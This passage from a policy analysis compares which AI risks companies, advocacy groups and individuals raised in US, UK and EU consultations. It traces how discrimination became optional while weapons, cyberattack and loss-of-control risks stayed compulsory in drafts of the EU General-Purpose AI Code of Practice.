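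True Ventures made one proposal that would help with risks too rare for a single firm to notice. It suggested a centre where companies would share intelligence about security threats to AI, and a law limiting their liability. But the proposal covers attacks, not ordinary errors like the misranked stroke, and True Ventures, as an investor in start-ups, would also gain from the liability limit.

Carvão and colleagues report that industry respondents rarely mentioned biased algorithms or equity. IBM was a partial exception. It argued that publishing a model lets more people find and fix its biases, but it did so to defend open models, which it favours. The three companies from outside the technology industry showed more interest in ethics. Johnson & Johnson wanted ethical considerations at the forefront of how people apply AI models, and PepsiCo warned about the consequences of hasty implementation.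 Three companies are too few to show that firms that buy AI worry more than firms that sell it, but their responses are a reason not to treat industry as a single group.

### What everyone else raised

About 93% of the submissions came from individuals, and IFP found that about 95% of these concerned copyright, often its effect on artists. More than 90% were very short, negative and without substantive proposals. If the 95% figure is right, about 470 of the 9,313 individuals wrote mainly about something else. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses that complained of stolen creative work, lost jobs, environmental damage and risks to national security. Most were hostile to AI and gave no detailed policy advice, and a few called for AI development to stop.

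Individuals had written much the same in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, asked how to hold AI systems and their makers accountable, so the wording of the notice probably doesn't explain their answers. Imbue, an AI company that analysed the 2023 comments, found that individuals worried much more about job loss and copyright than about discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Like companies, individuals seem to write mostly about harm to themselves.

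Imbue analyzed responses to a question about accountability, so respondents had reason to discuss harm. It found that corporations and industry groups generally argued for self-regulation without giving specifics about the harm it would prevent, while non-profits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards. The 2025 notice is therefore probably not the only reason companies said little about harm.

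Advocacy groups differed most clearly from industry. IFP found that they focused on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. In the submissions Carvão and colleagues read, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights described people who had lost jobs, loans or housing, or been wrongly arrested, because of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of abuses in policing and surveillance and wanted public comment to "weed out bogus products" before the government buys them.

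Most of these harms are neither emergent nor long-term. A biased loan decision happens today, and the lender could often find the bias in its own records. Yet discrimination is the best-documented omission by companies. Frontier developers avoided civil rights as a topic, industry respondents rarely mentioned discrimination, and advocates who read the same notice wrote about it at length. This doesn't fit the common claim very well. Companies seem to leave out harm that falls on other people, including harm that is already happening, as the investor filings also showed.

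Among the other groups, Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation gave a clear example of a systemic risk. It warned that people could use AI to manufacture the appearance of public agreement and manipulate voters, and called this an existential challenge to free societies. The risk is systemic because the damage would build up across many systems and messages.

Universities tended to emphasise basic science and infrastructure, which in practice often means research money and computing power for universities. Think tanks concentrated on security and export controls. Carvão and colleagues discuss only two organisations as safety advocates, Anthropic and Intel, and both are companies. Their sample included the Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, but they quote nothing from it. They also quote nobody on the danger of many firms failing together because they use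 the same model. That danger may well appear in the 10,068 responses, but no published analysis has counted mentions of it, so there is no basis for calling it an industry omission.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) uses topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare subgroups of respondents such as academia, individuals and the private sector. Individuals voiced strong concerns about AI's impact on life, while the other groups were more concerned with how AI develops. If that is right, the main division is between individuals and organisations of every kind, with academics on the same side as companies. But topic modelling measures how much a group writes about a subject, so it can't show whether the group is warning of a danger or dismissing one.

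The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined 755 comments from organisations and academics, slightly more than IFP did. It found that organisations were split between those that mainly wanted faster innovation and those that wanted more safeguards. Many, even some that shared the administration's aims, asked for guardrails on high-risk uses. A federal privacy law and guidance on copyright were also common requests, but the government left the guardrails, the law and the guidance out of its finished plan.

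### Sixteen companies and nine thousand others

Carvão and colleagues also classified the full set of responses, though this is mostly weaker evidence than the 45 submissions. A language model assigned each response to big tech, small tech or civil society, and labelled it with up to two of six outlooks on AI. These include "accelerationists", who want speed and little regulation, "safety advocates", who want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risk, and "national security hawks", who treat AI as a strategic asset.

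The researchers first compared two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched for about 99% of the groups and 85% of the outlooks. The researchers chose Gemini because it cost much less. They then added rules for ambiguous cases, had the model discard 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, and corrected a few mistakes by hand. That left 16 responses from big tech, 249 from small tech and 9,318 from civil society.

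If the two models disagreed at the same rate across all 9,583 responses, they would label about 1,400 differently, more than five times the number that technology companies sent. Even when the models agree, the label may be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistake, so both could misread a company's submission in the same way.

The instructions to the model are probably a bigger problem. The model had to label a comment a national security hawk if it emphasised American leadership in a global contest. It could not label such a comment "responsible AI", even if the comment mentioned risk governance, unless the focus was clearly on fairness or ethics. The White House had asked about American dominance, so a company that described a real danger in the language of the notice would tend to be labelled a hawk. Because each comment could receive only two labels,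 a third concern would not be recorded. The model could also apply the "safety advocate" label loosely, as it did with Intel, largely for proposals about secure hardware and data. The outlooks are better evidence of how respondents framed their arguments than of which risks they named.

The groups are also awkward. The big tech group has only 16 members, so each company makes up about 6% of it, and it includes Uber, Verizon and Lockheed Martin, which are not typical AI developers. The civil society group includes individuals, universities and charities such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. But it also includes every trade association, including the US Chamber of Commerce, and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and Boeing.

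Removing the business groups from civil society would barely change its percentages, because nearly everyone in the group is an individual. Subtracting the 265 technology companies and investors from IFP's 721 organisations leaves about 450, or roughly 5% of the civil society group. Any percentage for "civil society" therefore mostly reflects individuals, nearly all of whom wrote about copyright, and is almost no evidence of whether advocacy groups raise long-term risks.

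The close reading is better evidence, but Carvão and colleagues chose the 45 submissions themselves, and only eleven came from outside business. Carvão is also a former executive of IBM, one of the companies in the sample. All of these analyses count or summarise subjects, and none tests how well respondents supported their warnings. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) comes closer to that question by examining how people introduce evidence to regulators through public comments.

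### A direct question about risk in Britain

In Question 5 of its consultation, the UK government directly asked respondents whether they agreed that the five principles its white paper had proposed for regulators would cover the risks posed by AI "when implemented effectively". The principles were safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's official reply to the consultation, reports that more than half agreed.

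That result is hard to interpret. A principle as broad as "safety" covers nearly any danger if regulators apply it well, and respondents were told to assume regulators would. Those who disagreed mostly complained about weak enforcement or unprepared regulators, so they rejected the assumption instead of naming a missing risk. A few said the question's terms were unclear.

Question 6 was more open and asked what was missing from the principles. In the officials' summary of the answers, "many" means a lot of respondents but not more than half, "some" means between a tenth and a fifth, and "a few" means less than a tenth. Many respondents wanted the principles to mention human rights. Some asked for more on operational resilience, such as cybersecurity and over-reliance on AI. Only a few raised systemic risks and wider effects on society, and those who raised systemic risks tended to mean disinformation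 and interference in elections, not failures that spread from firm to firm. When another question invited any other thoughts, a few respondents mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

Officials also ran a smaller consultation on the white paper's impact assessment, their estimate of what the policy would cost and achieve. They asked whether the case for acting "comprehensively covers and evidences current and future harms", and more than half of respondents disagreed. Nearly half thought the government hadn't dealt adequately with every risk, and many of them pointed to unexpected harms or to existential and systemic risks.

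Asking about future harms seems to make people mention them, which probably explains part of the difference, but this isn't a clean test. The impact assessment drew only 64 responses, so "many" of "nearly half" can't be much more than 15. The main consultation had 359 usable responses after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam, so "a few" could be as many as 35. People who read an impact assessment closely enough to comment on it may also think more about risk than others do.

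Two other questions show how officials can steer respondents from a risk to a different subject. Officials asked businesses how they manage AI risk, which a company can answer fully without naming a danger. Nearly half of the organisations that answered described risk assessment processes. Officials also asked what difficulties foundation models would create for regulators "trying to determine legal responsibility". Some respondents observed that one such model can underlie many applications in many sectors, and that the developer and the companies using it each lack information that the other has. Both contribute to the shared-model problem in the hospital case. But because the question was about legal responsibility, the answers that officials summarise are about who would be liable after a failure, not about every user failing at once.

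The summary doesn't show who raised which risk. Most responses came from a category that combines industry and business with trade unions and trade associations, so a union worried about layoffs could be in the same category as a company planning them. Officials also note that many people in the creative industries sent identical or very similar responses about copyright, as individuals did in the United States.

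The government did separate the groups in its notes on 19 roundtables. At seven for industry, participants talked about access to good data, compliance costs for small firms, open-source developers' liability, and rules that might entrench the market leaders. At three with small businesses, civil society and special interest groups, participants talked about fairness, AI's harm to marginalised communities and the difficulty of getting redress. Academics and think tanks had three roundtables, and according to the notes, only they argued that safety measures should take account of both immediate and long-term risks.

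This pattern fits the common claim, but it may also reflect the topics, which officials chose. One of the three academic events was about AI safety, while the industry events covered subjects such as technical standards and international compatibility. People at a meeting on safety will naturally talk more about long-term risk than people at a meeting on standards. The notes also run to only a few paragraphs per group, so officials could have left out a company's warning when they condensed the discussion.

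The government's reply lists 207 online respondents but only summarises their views, so checking the summary means relying on organisations that posted their own submissions. UK Finance, the trade body for more than 300 banking and finance firms, posted its submission as *AI Whitepaper* (2023). It supported the principles and asked the government not to add new guidance to existing rules.

UK Finance also raised risks beyond narrow operational and commercial ones. It warned that criminals could use AI for fraud, and it said officials should prioritise reviewing publicly available generative AI as a potential gap in regulation. It said a vendor may reasonably think its model poses little risk while a customer uses it in a risky way, which could leave the customer without the information it needs. It added that harm may be hard to trace when a bank uses AI for a broad analysis that later feeds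 into decisions about individual customers. None of its key messages concerns many banks relying on the same model, although a body with 300 members is better placed than any one bank to notice that.

In its question-by-question summary, the government probably comes closest to the fraud warning when it reports that a few respondents worried about malicious use of widely available models. A reader of the summary couldn't tell that a trade body had made criminal misuse one of its main points. One submission can't represent British industry, but this one shows that a summary can make companies' concerns look narrower than they were.

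### Who raised which risk

The table below combines the American submissions with the British roundtables and UK Finance's response. It leaves out the rest of the UK's written responses because officials don't say which groups they came from. "Raised" followed by a name means only that this respondent raised the risk, not that its whole group did. "No evidence" means none of these sources shows whether the group raised the risk, so the group may still have raised it. Copyright, jobs, crime and discrimination have their own rows because people wrote so much about them and they don't fit neatly into the other kinds of risk.

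| Risk | Companies and trade bodies | Advocacy groups | Academics and think tanks | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Raised (Intel, on data security) | Raised (Electronic Frontier Foundation, on products that don't work) | Raised (UK roundtables, on tracing what caused a harm) | No evidence |
| Commercial | Raised often, especially the cost of regulation | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
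| Crime and hostile states | Raised (CrowdStrike, Microsoft, UK Finance) | No evidence | Think tanks focused on security | Raised by some, as a risk to national security |
| Discrimination and civil rights | Rarely raised | Raised often | Raised (Allen Lab) | Raised much less than jobs and copyright in the 2023 US consultation |
| Copyright and jobs | Raised (PepsiCo, on automation) | Raised often, on intellectual property | No evidence | Raised by nearly all, mostly copyright |
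| Emergent | Raised (Anthropic, on dangerous capabilities) | No evidence | Raised (Allen Lab, on manipulating voters) | No evidence |
| Systemic: many firms failing together | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Long-term | Largely absent, except for Anthropic | No evidence | Raised (UK roundtables) | Uncontrollable systems raised much less than jobs and copyright in the 2023 US consultation |

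## Which risks did the EU's AI consultations leave out or downgrade?

The American and British submissions show which dangers companies chose to write about, but not how seriously they take the dangers they left out. Two European consultations add to this evidence. In 2020 the European Commission asked every respondent to rate the same six worries about AI. In 2024 and 2025, a group of experts wrote three drafts and a final version of a code for companies that make general-purpose models. Each version listed dangers that the makers of the most capable models should assess, so readers can see when a risk moved down the list and compare the change with what companies had asked for.

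### Six worries to rate

The European Commission's 2020 consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June, and the Commission proposed the AI Act ten months later. The Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the consultation's three topics: support for AI in the economy, a future legal framework, and safety and liability.

Respondents scored six worries from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"): that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder for victims to get compensation, or be inaccurate. They also scored six possible legal requirements: good training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety.

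All six worries that respondents could rate are about what an AI system might do to the people it affects. Respondents could not rate the danger of a whole industry relying on one model, or of a harm that takes twenty years to appear. They could add comments, but after rating six worries they probably wouldn't think hard about others. If few respondents raised systemic or long-term risks, the Commission's choice of questions is at least part of the reason.

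*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analyses 505 of the 1,216 contributions. It leaves out those from private citizens and organisations based outside the EU, as well as 460 that didn't identify the sender. About 40% of the 505 came from companies and business associations. The table gives the paper's estimated average scores.

| Group | Worry about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
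|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Companies worried less than everyone else, and the gap is too large to be chance, but they still rated the six worries nearly 4 out of 5 on average. So companies mostly agree that a danger matters when officials ask them about it. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation for companies' silence about discrimination in the American consultation five years later. The evidence is weak, though, because the respondents were mostly different companies, and a high score on a questionnaire doesn't commit a company to anything.

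If companies mainly play down harm to other people, the gap should be wide for discrimination and narrow for inaccuracy, which is a fault in their own product. But Tallberg and colleagues analysed the questions one at a time and found much the same pattern for each. European companies in 2020 seem to have been more relaxed about AI in general, which fits neither the common claim nor the idea that companies report only the harm they would bear themselves.

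Technology companies, about a quarter of the business respondents, rated the worries roughly 0.4 points lower than other businesses did. That difference could be due to chance, and they supported mandatory requirements about as much as other businesses did. The study also found a wider gap between business and everyone else in countries with a strong AI industry. A company's predicted worry falls from about 4.1 where the industry is weakest to about 3.8 where it is strongest. People who work closely with a technology may know that some fears are exaggerated, or they may have more to lose from a strict law. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

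The written comments show some of the difference in tone. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation put more emphasis "on concerns than on opportunities". PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, wrote about AI in policing and immigration control.

### The models missing from the 2021 proposal

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk and came with many duties, while a spam filter had almost none. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the proposal had no rules specifically for such models. A company that built a hiring tool on another developer's model would therefore have had to meet the duties for the tool, even though only that developer knew how the model was trained.

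The evidence doesn't establish that industry failed to mention the risks of general-purpose models. None of the scored questions was about these models, and Tallberg and colleagues mainly studied the scores, so their results can't show whether anyone raised the subject in a comment. The Commission published the full responses, and searching them could settle the matter, but no published analysis seems to have done this. Industry's interests were also divided, since a developer might have been glad to stay outside the law, while a company that rented models had a good reason to ask for rules on its supplier.

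The consultation closed about two weeks after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. GPT-3 made the idea of one system for many tasks widely known, but hardly anyone could buy that kind of product yet, so it would be harsh to blame a hospital supplier or a car maker for overlooking it.

Lawmakers filled the gap later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the member states adopted a version of the Act with rules for general-purpose AI. They must have started work on those rules before the launch, so ChatGPT can't fully explain them, but it made the subject urgent. In 2023 the European Parliament added a set of duties for "foundation models".

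By then companies clearly knew about the issue, and the dispute was over how strict the rules should be. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes large technology companies lobbying, with support from major member states, to limit the regulation of foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final negotiations were held in private and produced a compromise. The Act sets general duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, and a code of practice fills in the details.

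### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk under the Act.

Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, wrote the drafts. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, chose the experts and checked that they had no financial interest in the outcome. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The experts could adopt a rule even if most participants disliked it.

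Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts also held workshops for model providers, the companies that the Code would bind.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, is the most detailed account of who had access to the experts. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and they relied on lobby papers, not all of them public, and on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. They report that fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend only working groups and large plenary meetings, where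 they typed questions in advance and voted on which ones the experts should answer. They could not speak during the meetings and could comment only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

Google also complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the developers had more direct contact with the people writing the text. *How US firms are weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, adds that leading US companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version near the end.

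There are reasonable arguments for the separate workshops. The Act gives providers a part in drawing up a code but says only that others may support the process. Only providers can sign the Code, and they know best what they can test. The experts were also free to meet anyone else who asked.

The workshops left almost no public record. Insiders told the two campaign groups that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but never did. The thirteen experts also signed agreements not to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer used a workshop to warn about a danger that nobody else had thought of.

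Summaries of the submissions could also have left out risks. According to the campaigners' sources, outside consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the experts. One of the firms, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a summary.

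### How the list of risks changed

The first draft, from November 2024, had a single list of six dangers. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists them as cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Automated AI research means using models to develop better models. *EU's draft AI code*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, explains the worry that this could speed up AI development and make it unpredictable.

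In December, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) split the list in two. Companies had to treat five risks as systemic under the AI Act, but only had to consider whether a longer list of others also qualified. The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to four, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* describes. The same four are in the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

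| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Compulsory, as part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
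| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory, if large-scale | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory, if illegal | Optional | The company decides whether it qualifies |

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief that compares all four versions, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcome the final text's removal of the two lists. A company must now consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and judge which are systemic risks under the AI Act. But it must always treat the four named dangers as systemic, so they still rank above the other risks. Torchio and Goodger also suggest that the second draft had already made large-scale discrimination optional, but that draft still included it among the five compulsory risks. It became optional in the third draft.

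The second draft's optional list included the risk that one fault brings down a whole system because everyone in it relies on a few models, as in the hospital example. A likely source is ALLAI, a Dutch group outside industry that promotes responsible AI. Its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) had asked the experts to add the concentration of models, providers that are "too big to fail", and lost jobs. The experts may equally have thought of the risk themselves.

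They had therefore heard of the shared-model problem and ranked it below the other dangers, probably for reasons not specific to this risk. The optional list also included risks to economic stability, the environment and people's ability to make their own decisions. It covered most of the dangers that build up across many firms. A company had to consider these dangers but could conclude that none needed further work.

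### Who wanted discrimination off the list

*Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional. That exact phrase is a heading in the second draft's compulsory list, and the next draft made it optional.

The claim about the identical wording is harder to check because it depends on lobby papers that the campaigners call confidential. But some of the companies' papers are public in Germany, where lobbyists must register what they send to the government. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a two-page paper and a ten-page paper on 10 February 2025, a month before the third draft. The two-page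 paper doesn't mention discrimination, so the request must come from another document, perhaps the ten-page paper. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) records a 102-page paper that Google sent to the same ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft closed.

Corporate Europe Observatory takes the matching words as proof that the two rivals coordinated their positions. They may have, or both may have copied a trade association's text. Either way, the two companies' requests would count as one opinion about discrimination, not two independent ones.

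The campaigners' report says that both companies objected to requirements that "go beyond the scope of the AI Act", but it doesn't quote their specific reasons for moving discrimination. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. One could argue that discrimination fails this test, since even a small, old model can reject loan applicants because of their race. Designing a nerve agent or breaking into a power grid plausibly does take an advanced model. Tech Policy Press describes the experts' apparent reasoning in much the same way.

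Defenders of the third draft also argued that many developers already followed their own safety frameworks, so a code built on those frameworks would be easier to comply with. Civil society groups replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in support made a serious attempt to cover human rights. If both sides are right, companies influenced the list of risks before they made any submissions, because the risks they had already chosen to test for were the easiest to make compulsory.

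The experts' published criteria suggest the same thing. In the second draft, they explain that they looked for risks that major international reports recognise, that a model's provider can assess, and that a provider or scientist has already shown how to assess. They also favoured harm that happens quickly, spreads from one system to another or can't be undone. A risk that companies have never measured does badly on some of these criteria, even if no lobbyist opposes it. Discrimination should have done reasonably well, since researchers have spent years testing models for bias and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered it.

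*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), opposes the change partly on legal grounds. It points out that the Act's preamble refers to international work that names bias and discrimination as risks. It also argues that the most capable models will make existing harms much larger, because so many products depend on them. One biased model can disadvantage the same group at thousands of employers, which no single biased employer could do. On this view, the risk is specific to advanced models because of their reach.

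*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible, argues that a code of practice should not narrow a law that legislators had agreed on. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that eight current and former members of the European Parliament told the commissioner of their "great concern". Their view is some evidence of what the legislators meant, though others who voted for the same text may have understood it differently.

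Companies disagreed among themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts models that others publish and took part in the provider workshops, warned in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the first draft might neglect risks supported by better evidence. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it objected that the third draft kept two of the "most problematic categories" of risk while weakening transparency, which it thought would hurt smaller organisations. CDT (2024) had similarly complained that the first draft favoured theoretical dangers over documented harm to people's rights. It also objected to the words "large-scale" and "illegal", since discrimination against a small minority may never reach a large scale.

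The sequence makes it plausible that Google and Microsoft influenced the change, but doesn't prove it. Hundreds of other submissions reached the experts at the same stage, and the experts had their own legal reason for the change. Another Microsoft request failed. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which it sent to the German ministry on 8 April, Microsoft asked for harmful manipulation to become optional. It argued that manipulation isn't specific to the most capable models, depends heavily on the product, is hard to measure in a model alone, and is already covered by a ban elsewhere in the Act. Most of these arguments apply to discrimination too, yet manipulation stayed compulsory.

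### Testing a model without its product

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (February 2025), Microsoft asked for the Code to cover only what a developer can do "exclusively at the model layer". This request could matter more than the placement of any single risk. The model is the trained software itself, while a product adds instructions, data, links to other programs and, usually, people who act on the output.

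Microsoft asked the experts to remove a duty to test a model for every existing and future use relevant to a risk. This complaint is reasonable, because a developer can't foresee every product its customers will build, and the customers know their own hospitals or banks much better. Microsoft also pointed out that the Act has separate rules for high-risk products, and that watching how customers use a model may invade their privacy. It offered to investigate reports from customers instead.

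Some dangers appear only when a model is in use. The second draft lists several conditions that affect how dangerous a model is, including its access to tools, its number of users, the degree of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. A model that gives harmless answers in a laboratory may still empty a bank account if someone gives it access to one. Two trading programs that each behave sensibly alone may cause a crash when they interact. A chatbot may become manipulative only once it can draw on months of conversations with a lonely user.

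In the hospital example, the developer would check how well the model reads a description of a stroke, and each vendor would check its own product. Nobody would have to find out what happens when one update reaches every hospital on the same day and the nurses have stopped checking the rankings. Only the developer knows how many hospitals depend on the model, so a rule that limited its checks to the model would excuse the one company that could see the problem. The Act's rules for high-risk products wouldn't fill this gap, because they apply to one product at a time and don't cover uses that the law considers less risky.

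In April, Microsoft also asked that developers report only confirmed serious incidents, not "near-misses", arguing that the wider duty was unclear and would use up limited resources. If a serious failure happens only five times a year across a whole industry, near-misses may be the only early evidence available, though they take time to record and many turn out to be nothing.

### Why the catastrophic risks survived

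Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control stayed compulsory through every draft, as did the possibility that AI systems might improve themselves beyond anyone's control. Discrimination, which happens today and which companies know about, did not stay compulsory. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies tend to leave out emergent and long-term dangers and have the best access to the people writing the rules.

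Part of the explanation is that the experts took the catastrophic risks from international reports, one of which Bengio chaired, and didn't need industry to name them. The compulsory list is therefore poor evidence of what companies would have raised on their own, but it shows that a consultation with strong industry access can produce rules about extreme dangers.

Companies may have put up less resistance to rules on these risks because compliance would cost them less. A developer that already tests its models for help with biological weapons would spend little more if required to do so, whereas assessing discrimination across thousands of customers' products would be new, expensive and likely to produce evidence for lawsuits. The developer's share of the harm can't explain the difference, because it is small for both biological attacks and discrimination. The cost explanation is an inference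 from what companies already did, and no developer is on record as giving it as a reason.

Copyright mattered more to companies than any of these risks. In a paper for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Someone from a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry resisted outside testing far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The common claim holds up well here, because copyright rules are a direct commercial risk to a company that trains models on other people's work.

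The catastrophic risks stayed on the list, but some of the duties attached to them became weaker. Under the third draft, a developer would have had four weeks after first notifying the AI Office about a new model to report the model's expected capabilities, its possible dangers and the developer's plans for dealing with them. Microsoft objected that these reports would usually be due before training was finished and would give a misleading picture. Torchio and Goodger report that the final text dropped the early assessments and requires developers to give regulators a full report only when they release a model.

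This leaves a gap for models that a company uses internally before release or never releases. Automated AI research would probably start inside a developer, so regulators might learn of it late even though it is part of a compulsory risk. Torchio and Goodger want developers to share interim reports earlier. They also criticise the loss of protections in earlier drafts for whistleblowers, who are among the few people who can show that a company knew about a danger and kept quiet.

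Industry didn't get everything it wanted here either. Microsoft wanted external assessment to be voluntary, but the final text requires it unless a model is similar to one a company has already shown to be safe enough.

In the second draft, the experts dropped the first draft's requirement that a company's report to the AI Office match the documents it used for its own decisions, since the rule might have left officials knowing less. Some respondents had objected that the requirement was onerous and would distort those decisions. For example, the experts said, lawyers might insist on approving any research into systemic risks under the AI Act before staff could start it.

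### The Code since August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Twenty-six companies had signed the Code by then, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, as Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025) reported. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it follows the transparency and copyright rules.

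Signatories that released new models were treated leniently for a year, until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By late 2026, the Code had been fully enforceable for only about four months, and only for newer models.

That is too short a time to tell whether companies treat discrimination or dependence on a shared model as serious enough to assess. The public also sees only summaries of their safety reports, while the AI Office gets the full versions. METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote a sample *Safety and Security Framework*, based mainly on the third draft, that gives some idea of what a company might do. Its summary opens with the four compulsory dangers. A developer that copied this approach would have a serious plan for the risk of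 biological weapons but might never look closely at who loses a job offer because of its model. The AI Office is due to review the Code by 2027, and Torchio and Goodger want the review to add an explicit mention of discrimination.

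## Do the companies building the most advanced AI raise catastrophic risks themselves?

The EU's Code doesn't show which dangers developers would raise unprompted, but they have raised many outside of consultations. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It seems odd to accuse these companies of missing long-term risks, and the statement is probably the best argument against that common claim.

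But people can sign a sentence about extinction without telling officials anything they could act on. A better test is whether the same companies raise the same dangers when a government asks for their views. The most useful danger to look for is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. This danger would come from the developer's own product, and it could happen without a criminal or foreign spy.

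### Four submissions to the White House

In its response to the AI Action Plan consultation, Anthropic (2025) wrote more about danger than OpenAI or Google. It expected that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields could exist by late 2026 or 2027. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. It had also tested R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Anthropic asked the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, build up its own ability to test models, and help developers protect their models from theft. It also wanted officials to track AI's effects on jobs and the tax base, a slow, economy-wide risk of the kind that companies supposedly leave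 out.

The remark about Claude is evidence that a company will sometimes report a danger in its own product. But Anthropic had little to lose from the remark, because it had published the same finding ten days earlier in the safety document that accompanied the model.

Anthropic didn't explicitly mention loss of control. The closest it came was a request for a study of security requirements to "ensure sufficient control over" highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own. The request is the last item in a list about espionage and computer security. An official who already worried about loss of control might have recognized the concern, but most would have read it as another point about security.

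OpenAI (2025) mentioned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single parenthetical remark. It wrote much more about China and warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks", though it also asked the government to develop tests for the same weapons and cyber threats. Neither company mentioned loss of control, though both wrote about progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

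| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Named, with results from its own tests | Named | Named |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Hinted at | Absent | Absent |
| Racing between developers | Absent, apart from the race with China | Absent, apart from the race with China | Absent, apart from global competition |
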